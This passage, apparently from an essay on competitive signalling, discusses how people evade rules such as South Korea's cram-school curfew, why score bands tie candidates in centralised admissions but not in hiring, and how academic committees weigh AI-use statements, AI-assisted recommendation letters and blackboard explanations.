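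Some rules fail because people evade them, even before competition shifts to a new signal. Krishna and colleagues cite a report that South Korea ordered cram schools to close by 10 p.m., and that some moved into residential buildings or blacked out their windows.

Score bands are more likely to keep candidates tied in a centralised admissions system than in hiring. The model assigns college places by exam rank alone, so a student has no other way to show that she is better than others in her band. An employer given banded scores can still compare candidates by school, references or interview. On Freelancer.com, employers put more weight on reviews when cover letters were no longer very informative.

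Academic committees have similar alternatives, each open to its own kind of manipulation. Fortnow expects that if committees judge candidates by their statements about how they used AI, candidates will word the statements carefully or mislead. In his view, recommendation letters are already as positive as their writers can make them without lying, and AI now seems to write many of them. An explanation at a blackboard is harder to fake because the committee can ask questions, but it takes up the time of everyone in the room, so a department can use it only for the few candidates it has already selected using another signal.
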